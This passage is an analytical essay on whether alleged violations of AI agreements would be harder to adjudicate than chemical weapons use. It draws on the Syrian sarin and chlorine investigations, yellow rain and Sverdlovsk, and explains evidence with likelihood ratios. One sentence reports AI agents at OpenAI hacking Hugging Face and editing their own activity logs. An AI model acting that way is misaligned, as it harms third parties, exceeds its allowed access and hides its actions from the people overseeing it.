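# Whether alleged violations of AI agreements would be harder to adjudicate than chemical weapons use

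## The question and the argument that AI would be harder

When one government accuses another of violating an arms control agreement, somebody has to examine the evidence, reach a finding and persuade other governments to act on it. Adjudication here means deciding by an agreed procedure whether an alleged violation happened and who is responsible. The fullest recent record of this process comes from chemical weapons cases. International investigators examined blood, soil and munition fragments from attacks in the Syrian civil war and published findings against the Syrian government, which continued to deny all the accusations with Russia's support.

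Governments and researchers now discuss agreements that would limit how states train or use artificial intelligence (AI) models. An accusation under such an agreement would rest mostly on digital evidence and concern machines and work that look much like ordinary commercial computing. Would it be even harder to settle than an accusation of chemical weapons use? The intuitive answer is yes, but it depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

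### What an accusation contains

An alleged violation raises three questions: did the act happen, who did it, and did it break the rule? In chemical weapons cases, the third is usually the easiest to answer. The treaty forbids the use of chemical weapons under any circumstances, so a government that admitted to dropping sarin, a nerve agent, on a town would have no legal defense. The dispute is usually over whether the attack happened and who carried it out.

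With AI, the difficulty could well be deciding whether the admitted facts amount to a violation. Suppose a treaty capped the compute, measured as the number of operations chips perform, that any one training run may use. A state might admit to everything investigators saw in its data centre and name the company that ran the machines, but still insist that they saw four small runs, not one large one.

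The difficulty also depends on what stage a dispute has reached. An intelligence service can confidently detect a violation from one intercepted phone call. Proving the violation to a neutral body is harder, because showing the intercept means losing the source. Even if the neutral body is fully convinced, many governments may refuse to accept its finding. People who argue that AI agreements "cannot be verified" may be referring to detection, proof or acceptance, and each needs a different remedy. Better sensors, for example, help with detection but do almost nothing to get governments to accept a finding.

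### The conventions and the Syria investigators

Two treaties are the basis for comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, but a state can take a complaint to the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the same activities for chemical weapons and also bans their use. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects chemical plants and can investigate alleged attacks.

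Three bodies investigated alleged chemical weapons use in Syria. The head of the OPCW set up the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, but its mandate did not include identifying who was responsible. The Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015 to identify, as far as feasible, the people, groups or governments behind any incident in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found chemical weapons use certain or likely. The Mechanism had a three-member leadership panel and a staff of 23, and its mandate lapsed in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give the organisation the power of attribution, which means identifying who carried out an act. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team now does this work.

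The team makes a finding when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it, meaning that a careful person could believe it based on reliable information that fits together. This standard is much lower than criminal proof. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a test in the same words to issue an arrest warrant, but they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The lower standard suits the team's job because the team is not a court and punishes nobody. A finding on reasonable grounds can stand even when the available evidence does not exclude every other explanation, so the accused may still have a plausible denial. A comparison with AI would be unfair if it required more certainty from AI evidence than was required of the chemical investigators.

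### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Comparing a blood sample with a server log requires a common measure. Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false.

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the accusation is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the accusation is false)

The ratio tells an observer how far to move. If the observer's belief before seeing the evidence takes the form of odds (the prior odds), then the odds afterwards (the posterior odds) follow by multiplication:

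posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the accusation is true, a probability of 20 per cent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the odds to 250 to 1, or better than 99 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 1.2 raises them only to 0.3 to 1, or about 23 per cent.

A trace is anything, physical or digital, that a prohibited act leaves behind and an investigator can examine. A trace that is strong evidence need not be more typical of a violation than one that is weak evidence. Suppose a chemical marker appears in victims' blood in 90 per cent of real attacks and 0.09 per cent of false alarms. The marker is then 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. Suppose also that a data centre draws a certain high level of power in 90 per cent of prohibited training runs and 75 per cent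 of lawful ones. That power draw is only 1.2 times as likely in a prohibited run as in a lawful one. An investigator who asks only whether the trace is what a violation would look like will answer yes in both cases. The marker is stronger evidence only because innocent conduct produces it far less often.

Weak evidence can add up if the pieces are independent, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. It takes 38 such pieces with a ratio of 1.2 each to match one piece with a ratio of 1,000. But power bills, job logs and chip inventories that one operator hands over from one data centre are close to a single piece of evidence, because one decision to lie would account for all of them.

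The same arithmetic shows why excellent laboratory work can fail to convince an observer who suspects that the sample was planted. Suppose the observer thinks there is a one in twenty chance that somebody would plant such a sample even if the accused were innocent. Then the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20 for that observer, however precise the chemistry, and odds of guilt of 1 to 4 can rise no higher than 5 to 1. Investigators keep a chain of custody, the documented record of who held a sample or file from collection to analysis, because a good record lowers the chance of planting and lets the chemistry count for more. The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting odds. A close ally of the accused who begins at 1 to 10,000 is still at 1 to 10 after evidence with a ratio of 1,000. Two observers can therefore both reason correctly from the same report and still disagree about whether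 the accused is guilty.

### What states have promised about AI

As of December 2026, no publicly known binding agreement between states limits the training of AI models, and existing promises have little substance, so there is little a state could be accused of breaking.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. They did not define control or give anyone the right to check compliance.

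In September 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Until they do, neither could show that the other had wrongly failed to report an incident. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange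 good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but such an exchange would not create a rule that either side could break.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the interview, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the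 second might cover only the order that opens a campaign. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the two have yet to settle which operations count as major. If one accused the other of a violation, the dispute would stall over what the rule was before anyone examined a log file.

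The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page promise by companies, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI on 29 September 2026. It asks each company for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no enforceable federal requirement, according to an India Narrative analysis reported by IANS. No foreign government is a party to it, so a breach would give no other state a claim.

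Autonomous weapons come closest to an exception, because a treaty text on them may emerge. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

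Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to launch negotiations on a rulebook immediately but failed. The convention works by consensus, so any single member can block a decision (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. In its statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. There might therefore be rules on autonomous weapons in 2028, but they might not be binding.

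For now, the AI side of the comparison has to rest on verification proposals and on accusations that states already make under other rules. In one current dispute, the US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China replies that the United States wants to hold back Chinese companies and build a monopoly, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The two governments have no agreed procedure for finding out who is right.

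### The argument that AI would be harder

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, said on Fox News in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured a commitment on AI. He contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press. The Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, published the week before the visit, reported that top US officials also doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement.

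Sacks gave no technical reason for the claim in the quoted remarks, which he made while arguing against a slowdown that he thought would let China win the contest. Researchers who design verification methods dispute his claim, largely because big training runs need many specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a verifiable international regime with mutual monitoring, but his support for one does not show that it would work.

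Sacks's claim is also only about detection, meaning whether the United States would know that China was cheating. Even if he is wrong, AI accusations could still be very hard to adjudicate, because a government that knows about a violation may be unable to prove it to others. The fuller argument that AI violations would be harder to adjudicate than chemical weapons use needs five premises.

1. AI violations leave less specific traces. Sarin leaves breakdown products in a victim's blood that have almost no other source. A training run leaves heat, electricity use, log entries and model files, and a run just over a legal limit leaves much the same ones as a run just under it.

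2. Those traces have innocent explanations. This is the problem of dual use, the property of a material, machine or activity that serves both lawful and prohibited purposes. Even a perfect record of what the chips did might leave the purpose open. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, divided possible AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks, and a network log of a break-in could fit either.

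3. The traces point less firmly to a culprit. A bomb dropped from the air implies an air force. A computing job may come from a rented server, a private company or a stolen account. It may even come from software acting without orders: in July 2026 some 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face and edited their own activity logs, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim, according to the Los Angeles Times.

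4. Denial therefore works better. The accused needs only a story that the evidence does not exclude, and weaker evidence excludes fewer stories.

5. Neutral examiners will see less. A chemical attack can leave victims and craters on ground that the accused does not control. The evidence of a training run sits in data centres that the accused state or its companies do control, among commercial and military secrets that they have lawful reasons to protect.

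The premises on specificity and on innocent explanations overlap, but one can hold without the other. Chip records might establish beyond serious doubt that a run of a given size took place, which would be a very specific trace, while the state still claimed that the model forecasts the weather. In terms of the likelihood ratio, both premises mean that innocent conduct often produces the same evidence as a violation. The premise about culprits needs a separate ratio because it tests a different proposition, "this government did it". Evidence with a ratio of 1,000 for whether something happened can have a ratio close to 1 for who was behind it. The claim about denial follows from the claims before it and fails if they fail. The claim about examiners is independent of the others, because even otherwise conclusive evidence can't settle the matter if no neutral party can look at it, or if the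 party who hands it over could have altered it.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the quality of evidence decides such disputes. If governments instead accept or reject findings based on their alliances, a ratio of 1,000 and a ratio of 1.2 lead to the same result. In that case, getting a finding accepted could not be harder for AI, because it has already been as hard as it can be in the chemical weapons cases.

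Syria gives some reason to suspect this. In October 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and within weeks Russia had blocked the renewal of the mechanism's mandate. Yet the OPCW's members voted the following year to create a new attribution team, which suggests they thought findings made some difference. Perhaps evidence persuades states with no strong stake in the answer, but not the accused state and its allies. If so, the weakness of AI traces would make those uncommitted states harder to persuade, and how much that mattered would depend on how many of them there are.

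## The physical traces of chemical and biological attacks

The argument that AI violations leave less specific traces depends on chemical attacks leaving very specific ones, which only some do. Sarin has no peaceful use, and laboratories have identified its residues years after an attack. Chlorine is harder to link to an attack, because industry uses it in bulk and the gas disperses quickly. In the "yellow rain" affair of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of toxin warfare, based partly on yellow spots that most scientists who have studied them now attribute to bees.

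### Sarin

Sarin breaks down quickly in the open, so investigators mostly look for what it turns into. Moisture converts it first into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid and then, more slowly, into methylphosphonic acid. The first compound is close to proof that sarin was present, because it has practically no other source. The second is weaker evidence, since several other nerve agents break down into it. In the body, sarin binds to blood proteins, and laboratories can detect the altered proteins for weeks. Sarin also contains impurities that depend on the raw materials and production method. Chemists can sometimes work out where the agent came from by comparing these impurities with those in a known stockpile.

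On 21 August 2013, rockets hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. A UN mission had arrived in the city three days earlier to investigate other allegations, and it reached the first suburb, Moadamiyah, five days after the attack. It had two hours there and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, according to its report (United Nations, 2013). The inspectors collected 30 environmental samples and examined 36 survivors, 34 of whom gave blood. Two laboratories tested the blood and two others tested the environmental samples.

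| Samples | One laboratory | Other laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Blood, Moadamiyah (15) | 14 positive | 15 positive |
| Blood, Zamalka (19) | 15 positive | 16 positive |
| Environmental, Moadamiyah (13) | No sarin; related compounds in 2 | No sarin; related compounds in 4 |
| Environmental, Zamalka and Ein Tarma (17) | Sarin in 10; related compounds in the other 7 | Sarin in all 17 |

In one laboratory 85 per cent of the blood samples tested positive, and in the other 91 per cent did; the two disagreed about only two people. *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (UN News, 2013) reports that Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, cited the lower figure when he called the results "overwhelming and indisputable". Local doctors had picked out the more severe cases for the mission to see, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many residents the gas reached.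 But this selection hardly weakens the evidence that someone used sarin, since people who have not been near sarin do not test positive for it.

The Moadamiyah results were less clear than the headline figures suggest. Neither laboratory found intact sarin in any of the 13 environmental samples, and both found related compounds in only one, a soil sample from an impact point. The environmental samples alone would have been weak evidence of a sarin attack in Moadamiyah, but the blood samples made the case strong. The survivors' symptoms could not have made it strong, because loss of consciousness, shortness of breath and constricted pupils are signs of poisoning by organophosphates, a class that includes common pesticides as well as nerve agents.

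Laboratory results like these also depend on the chain of custody, which the mission began before it entered the suburbs. Its chemists prepared the wipes for collecting residue, sealed them in clean vials and filmed themselves doing it. In the field, the team recorded the collection of each sample, and at least one inspector kept the sample with them until the team sealed and packed it. On 31 August the inspectors handed the samples to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched. Portions of the samples then went to separate OPCW-designated laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep that status.

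Using more than one laboratory guards against a mistake or bias in any one of them. The environmental laboratories also received unused wipes and solvents, to reveal any contamination from the mission's own equipment, and a soil sample that the OPCW had spiked with a known compound. Both laboratories found the compound in the spiked soil and reported nothing in the unused material.

But a seal protects a sample only after an inspector collects it. People had walked through the Ghouta sites and moved fragments before the mission arrived, and some arrived during the visit with other suspected munitions. The inspectors noted that somebody might be manipulating the evidence. A determined sceptic can therefore argue that someone contaminated the metal fragments. The blood samples are much harder to explain that way, because a forger would have had to expose dozens of people to sarin.

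The mission was more cautious about Jobar, another part of Damascus, where Syrian soldiers fell ill on 24 August 2013. The Syrian government had taken the soldiers' blood itself. The mission used DNA to confirm whose blood it was, and the samples tested positive for signs of sarin. But the inspectors had no environmental samples under their own chain of custody and no direct information about the weapon, so they concluded that they could not link the victims to the alleged event and site, according to the text of their final report in EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission*. The blood was very strong evidence that these men had been exposed to sarin, but much weaker evidence that somebody had attacked them in Jobar that day.

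The investigation of the attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017 is the best example of chemists tracing an ingredient of sarin to its source. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission never visited the town. The OPCW (2017) explained that nobody disputed the use of sarin or a very similar substance, and that the Syrian government had supplied material as evidence. According to a passage of the mission's report quoted by the website Al-Bab (2017), the samples contained sarin, along with impurities and breakdown products that depend on the production route and raw materials.

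The Joint Investigative Mechanism then commissioned a laboratory study of one of the sarin's ingredients. Chemists knew the composition of Syria's own version of that ingredient because Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and given up its declared stockpile. They found that the Khan Shaykhun sarin had most likely been made with the ingredient from the original Syrian stock, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons-United Nations* (2017). A preliminary review of results from earlier sarin attacks in Syria suggested that some of the same marker chemicals were present, though the Mechanism said this needed further study.

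The Mechanism stated in its report that the study identified the origin of an ingredient but not who had released the sarin. Somebody could have stolen the ingredient. The finding against the Syrian government therefore also depended on evidence that a Syrian aircraft had been close to the town at the right time, and on experts who judged that a heavy object travelling at high velocity, probably an aerial bomb, had made the crater. They worked from photographs, videos and satellite images because someone had filled the crater with concrete. They thought a bomb placed on the ground was less likely because it would have damaged the surroundings more, but they could not completely rule it out. The Mechanism also could not establish what type of aircraft had dropped the weapon or whether it had taken off from the Shayrat air base, as its head told the Security Council in a briefing summarised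 in UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

Sarin's residues can also last for years. Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish village of Birjinni in August 1988, and in June 1992 a team from Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch collected soil and metal from the bomb craters. Robin Black and colleagues at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, published the analysis in the *Journal of Chromatography A* in 1994. Six soil samples contained mustard gas or its main breakdown product. Six others contained the two acids that sarin leaves behind, and a painted metal fragment found with one of them still carried a trace of intact sarin. Investigators kept out of Birjinni for nearly four years could therefore still have shown that someone had used nerve agent there.

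### Chlorine at Kafr Zeita

Chlorine attacks are harder to prove from physical evidence. Companies use chlorine to purify water and to make plastics, medicines and paints. Once released, the gas reacts with whatever it touches and ends up as chloride, which is also in table salt. Its victims cough, wheeze and have burning eyes, as people do after inhaling many other irritants.

On 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder landed at Kafr Zeita, an opposition-held town north of the Syrian city of Hama, near a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. Early reports mentioned two cylinders, and investigators recovered one. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission concluded that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). In March 2024, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team began investigating who was responsible. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that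 a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and affecting dozens more (OPCW, 2026). Nobody died. The team based its finding on five kinds of evidence, each of which had a gap.

| Evidence | What the team had | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | A ruptured chlorine cylinder made in 2001, in OPCW storage since April 2017 | Industry uses identical cylinders |
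| Samples | 12 new samples from the cylinder and one earlier sample | Bleach produces one of the same markers |
| Modelling | More than 40,000 simulated drops | A slow, low aeroplane could also have caused the damage |
| Imagery | Authenticated photographs and videos, and satellite images of air bases | The next day's image of the suspected base was too poor to identify helicopter types |
| Witnesses | 53 statements, 22 of which described a helicopter attack | Memories were up to nine years old |

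The cylinder's markings showed that it was built to hold chlorine. That is almost no evidence of guilt, and in March 2026 the OPCW (2026) added a note to the table of markings that industrial gas cylinders are intended for multiple uses. The alterations were much stronger evidence. Photographs from the morning after the attack show a metal strap and a fin near the point of impact, and dents in the cylinder's head match a steel disc that someone had mounted over it. Fins and a heavy nose make a falling cylinder land head first and burst, and a water company has no reason to add either.

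The team still needed to show that the cylinder had released chlorine, with only the old, rusty cylinder to examine. It tested the rust first. Two designated laboratories measured 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams of chloride per gram in rust from the neck, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 in rust from the body. Ordinary rust in the countryside, far from the sea, contains almost no chloride. The difference is consistent with liquefied chlorine streaming out of the broken top. However, rust from the ring at the base contained 0.6 milligrams per gram, more than the body, which the team attributed to the cylinder tumbling down a slope after impact.

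Next, the team commissioned research into how chlorine affects the type of paint on the cylinder. The chemists identified a chlorinated fatty acid that forms when this paint reacts with reactive chlorine, and found 21 times as much of it just below the cylinder's neck as on its body. Bleach can produce the same compound, so to rule it out the team looked at a broken piece of the brass valve, which had turned red-brown by the morning after the attack. A forensic laboratory found that the surface of the brass, an alloy of copper and zinc, had lost most of its zinc, leaving a layer of nearly pure copper. The laboratory then exposed similar brass to three substances. Chlorine gas turned it the same red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly in a day.

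None of the three tests would have been convincing alone. Other sources of chloride could account for the salty rust, and bleach could account for the chlorinated paint. But it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three results on one cylinder, with the strongest traces of chloride and chlorinated paint around the neck. Because the substance leaves traces that can have other sources, the team worked out which rival explanation each test had not ruled out, then designed another test to exclude it.

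But all 12 samples came from the same cylinder, and even perfect chemical analysis could show only that this cylinder had once released chlorine. As at Jobar, someone still had to connect it to a place and a date. The Fact-Finding Mission received the cylinder more than six months after the attack, so no formal custody record covered the period when tampering would have been easiest. Photographs taken on 2 October 2016 partly filled that gap, because a munitions specialist could match the object in them to the cylinder in storage.

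The former Syrian government said its opponents had staged such attacks, and the team tested two versions of this claim. In the first, someone brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley and faked the damage and the chemical evidence. The investigators judged this highly unlikely because reproducing the pattern would have required skilled chemists and several different substances, and the earlier mission had found no trace of explosives on the metal. In the second version, someone moved a cylinder from an earlier, real chlorine attack. The color of the brass roughly indicated how recently the attack had happened. It was still vivid red-brown about 15 hours after the alleged attack, whereas the valve of a cylinder from a 2018 attack in Saraqib had visibly changed within 14 days. The team knew of no other chlorine cylinder attack near Kafr Zeita in the right period and said it could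 confidently rule out this version.

That may be a little too confident. The comparison with Saraqib shows that the colour changes within two weeks, but it does not distinguish a cylinder that burst the night before from one that burst two or three days earlier. For those few days, the team relied on the absence of any reported attack nearby rather than on chemical evidence. This inference is reasonable, given how closely people in the area watched for such attacks.

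Engineers had to assess whether the cylinder fell from the sky, as they did in the dispute over the cylinders found at Douma in 2018. One expert calculated that the damage required an impact at about 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. Another simulated over 40,000 drops to see which flights could produce this impact. A helicopter would have had to be above 800 metres if it was moving slowly, or above 550 metres if it was near its top speed. An aeroplane flying at 110 metres per second could also have done it from no higher than 150 metres. The team rejected the aeroplane because the crude straps would probably not have held the cylinder under a wing, and because flying so low and slowly to drop one cylinder made little tactical sense. The simulations ruled out a cylinder placed by hand, but the conclusion that the aircraft was a helicopter also relied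 on a judgment about military behaviour.

The witnesses' accounts matched the physical evidence on the main points, and at least 13 witnesses described a smell like chlorine-based cleaning products. Some details are less reliable. At least 14 described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the team put sunset at 18:16 and the attack between 19:00 and 19:40. Perhaps the witnesses remembered the cloud correctly and the light wrongly, which would not be surprising after so long. A finding based only on their statements would have been easy to dispute.

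The evidence was weakest on who flew the helicopter. The team mapped 13 air bases within range, excluded those held by the opposition, and found from satellite images that four of the others housed suitable helicopters. Witnesses, including at least five people who had been watching aircraft movements, pointed to Hama air base. But no flight log of the mission has appeared, and the Hama flight records that the new Syrian authorities gave the team in September 2025, after the old government fell, list no matching take-off. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its records. If so, the entry would be about as likely to be missing whether or not the air force carried out the attack, and the records are almost no evidence either way.

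### Yellow rain

Biological weapons use organisms and toxins that exist in nature, so the accused can offer an innocent explanation. Soviet officials, for example, blamed bad meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. The yellow rain affair shows most clearly that an accusation can fail for this reason even when the accuser has physical samples.

From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees who had fled from Laos to Thailand described aircraft releasing a yellow substance over their villages, after which people vomited, bled and died. Similar accounts came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found that they contained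 high levels of trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds that grow on grain. The State Department argued that these toxins did not occur naturally in the region in such amounts and accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies in Vietnam and Laos. In a longer 1982 report, the department attributed thousands of deaths to the attacks.

Mirocha later reported trichothecenes in more samples, including blood and urine from alleged victims. Joseph Rosen of Rutgers University found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained, along with polyethylene glycol, a synthetic chemical that moulds don't make. But other laboratories could not reproduce these results. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested dozens of samples and found no trichothecenes, as Julian Perry Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Matthew Meselson reported from declassified documents in *Yellow Rain* (1987), a *Foreign Policy*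 article. Porton Down found none either. A UN group of experts that investigated in 1981 and 1982 could neither confirm nor dismiss the charge.

Scientists who examined the yellow spots under a microscope found that they were largely pollen. US officials suggested that the attackers had mixed pollen with the toxin to help it enter the body. Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, and Thomas Seeley, an expert on honeybees, proposed that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from plants that grow in the region, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested their contents. Wild honeybees in Southeast Asia leave their nests in large numbers to defecate in flight, often too high for people on the ground to notice them. *Yellow Rain* (1985), published in *Scientific American*, describes the showers of yellow droppings that Seeley, Meselson and colleagues saw in Thailand. Chinese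 scientists had already reported in the 1970s that a yellow rain in Jiangsu province was bee droppings.

Bees explain the spots very well, but they do not account for the aircraft or for refugees' reports of sudden deaths. Those who still believe the charge argue that villagers may have collected bee droppings after a real attack because the droppings were the most visible thing on the leaves. They add that toxins can decay in storage, which might explain the negative tests, and that the blood results need a separate explanation. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer made the most systematic case for this side in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), which reviewed a large body of declassified evidence. They concluded that the evidence strongly supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons had been used, although they did not think a definitive judgment was possible.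 The US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

Critics reply that the accounts of aircraft and deaths had problems too. Many came second-hand from refugees who had heard that yellow spots meant poison, and when a US government team interviewed witnesses again, it often could not confirm the original stories. War, hunger and disease were also killing people in the same places. Villagers can have the toxins in their blood from eating mouldy grain, without any attack. The critics seem to me to have the stronger argument about the samples. It is harder to say whether some other chemical attack took place, because no sample has ever established what the agent would have been.

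### Why the three cases came out differently

These cases all had physical evidence, such as yellow spots on leaves or blood samples, but they differed in how likely investigators were to find that evidence if the accusation were false. With sarin, the probability is close to zero, because nothing else in a Damascus suburb produces the same compounds in people's blood. With chlorine, it started out high, and the investigators reduced it by testing what ordinary rust contains and what bleach does to brass before they drew a conclusion from either.

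The US government made its yellow rain accusation before anyone had measured that probability. When Haig announced the accusation, no one had thoroughly surveyed how often the toxins occur naturally in Southeast Asian plants and food, or how often the laboratory would report them in clean samples. False positives from the laboratory matter a great deal when an accuser tests many samples and publicises the positive ones. For example, a laboratory that wrongly reported a toxin in 5 per cent of clean samples (an invented figure) would produce about five positive results from every hundred harmless leaves. An accuser who publicised only those five would appear to have strong evidence, but its true likelihood ratio would be 1.

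Custody and repeat testing made the physical evidence weaker for yellow rain than for Ghouta and Kafr Zeita. Many of the yellow rain samples passed through refugees, fighters and journalists, often long after the alleged attacks, and when laboratories disagreed, no agreed procedure existed for deciding which was right. For Ghouta, two laboratories tested each set of samples from the start. The OPCW had kept the Kafr Zeita cylinder for seven years when chemists developed the paint test, so they could test it with a method that had not existed at the time of the attack.

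Comparing AI with sarin therefore makes AI evidence look weaker than it should. Chlorine is a fairer comparison because, like AI, it has many lawful uses and leaves traces that mean little individually. The Kafr Zeita team overcame much of that difficulty, but it needed the weapon itself and a laboratory that could reproduce the innocent explanations, and its finding came more than nine years after the attack.

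## Proving an attack compared with proving a secret programme

Residents could tell the Kafr Zeita investigators where and when the alleged violation took place. Someone investigating a prohibited training run would have no such starting point. A training run injures nobody, so no patients arrive at a hospital and no relatives demand an inquiry. Perhaps only the people who ordered the run know where it took place and over which weeks or months.

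Comparing a chemical attack with AI training therefore changes both the technology and the kind of violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both use and development, and an AI agreement could likewise restrict both how states deploy models and how they train them. The fair comparisons are between the two entries in each row of this table.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
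| Use | An attack, which has victims, a place and a time | A prohibited deployment, such as an AI-run attack on another country's networks, whose victims may notice it |
| Development | A secret laboratory or undeclared stockpile, with the evidence on the accused state's own territory | A training run above an agreed limit, with the evidence in the accused state's own data centres |

A secret nerve agent plant is harder to prove than the Ghouta attack. If a secret training run also turned out to be harder to prove than that attack, AI might not be the reason.

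Deploying an AI model is only partly comparable to using chemical weapons. Some deployments have victims who raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 break-in. But a state could also use a prohibited model secretly, for example to design weapons, and nobody outside would notice. That deployment would be as hard to investigate as a secret programme.

Investigators of a secret programme also learn much less from finding nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has either one hidden workshop or none, and that the workshop, if it exists, is equally likely to be at any of 100 suspected sites. Inspectors search 20 sites and find nothing. The chance of this result is 80 per cent if the workshop exists and 100 per cent if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. An observer who began at even odds would still put the probability of a hidden workshop at 44 per cent.

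### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. US agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. If the agencies were right, the leak gave investigators victims, a place and a date, which they usually lack when examining a secret programme.

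The Soviet explanation was hard to dismiss because much of it was true. Anthrax had circulated among the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that April. Officials put up posters warning against uninspected meat and confiscated it at checkpoints. In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak presented their account in the United States. They described 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin cases, and all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that some of the American scientists who heard them, including Matthew Meselson, found their account plausible but wanted more evidence, such as autopsy evidence.

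The official account began to weaken in 1990, when Russian newspapers started publishing interviews with local doctors who doubted it. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, but he gave no further details. The head of his own committee on chemical and biological disarmament then said he doubted the infection had come from the military facility.

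Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from sources including gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. By then, Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies in 1979 had concluded that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which the meat explanation could not account for.

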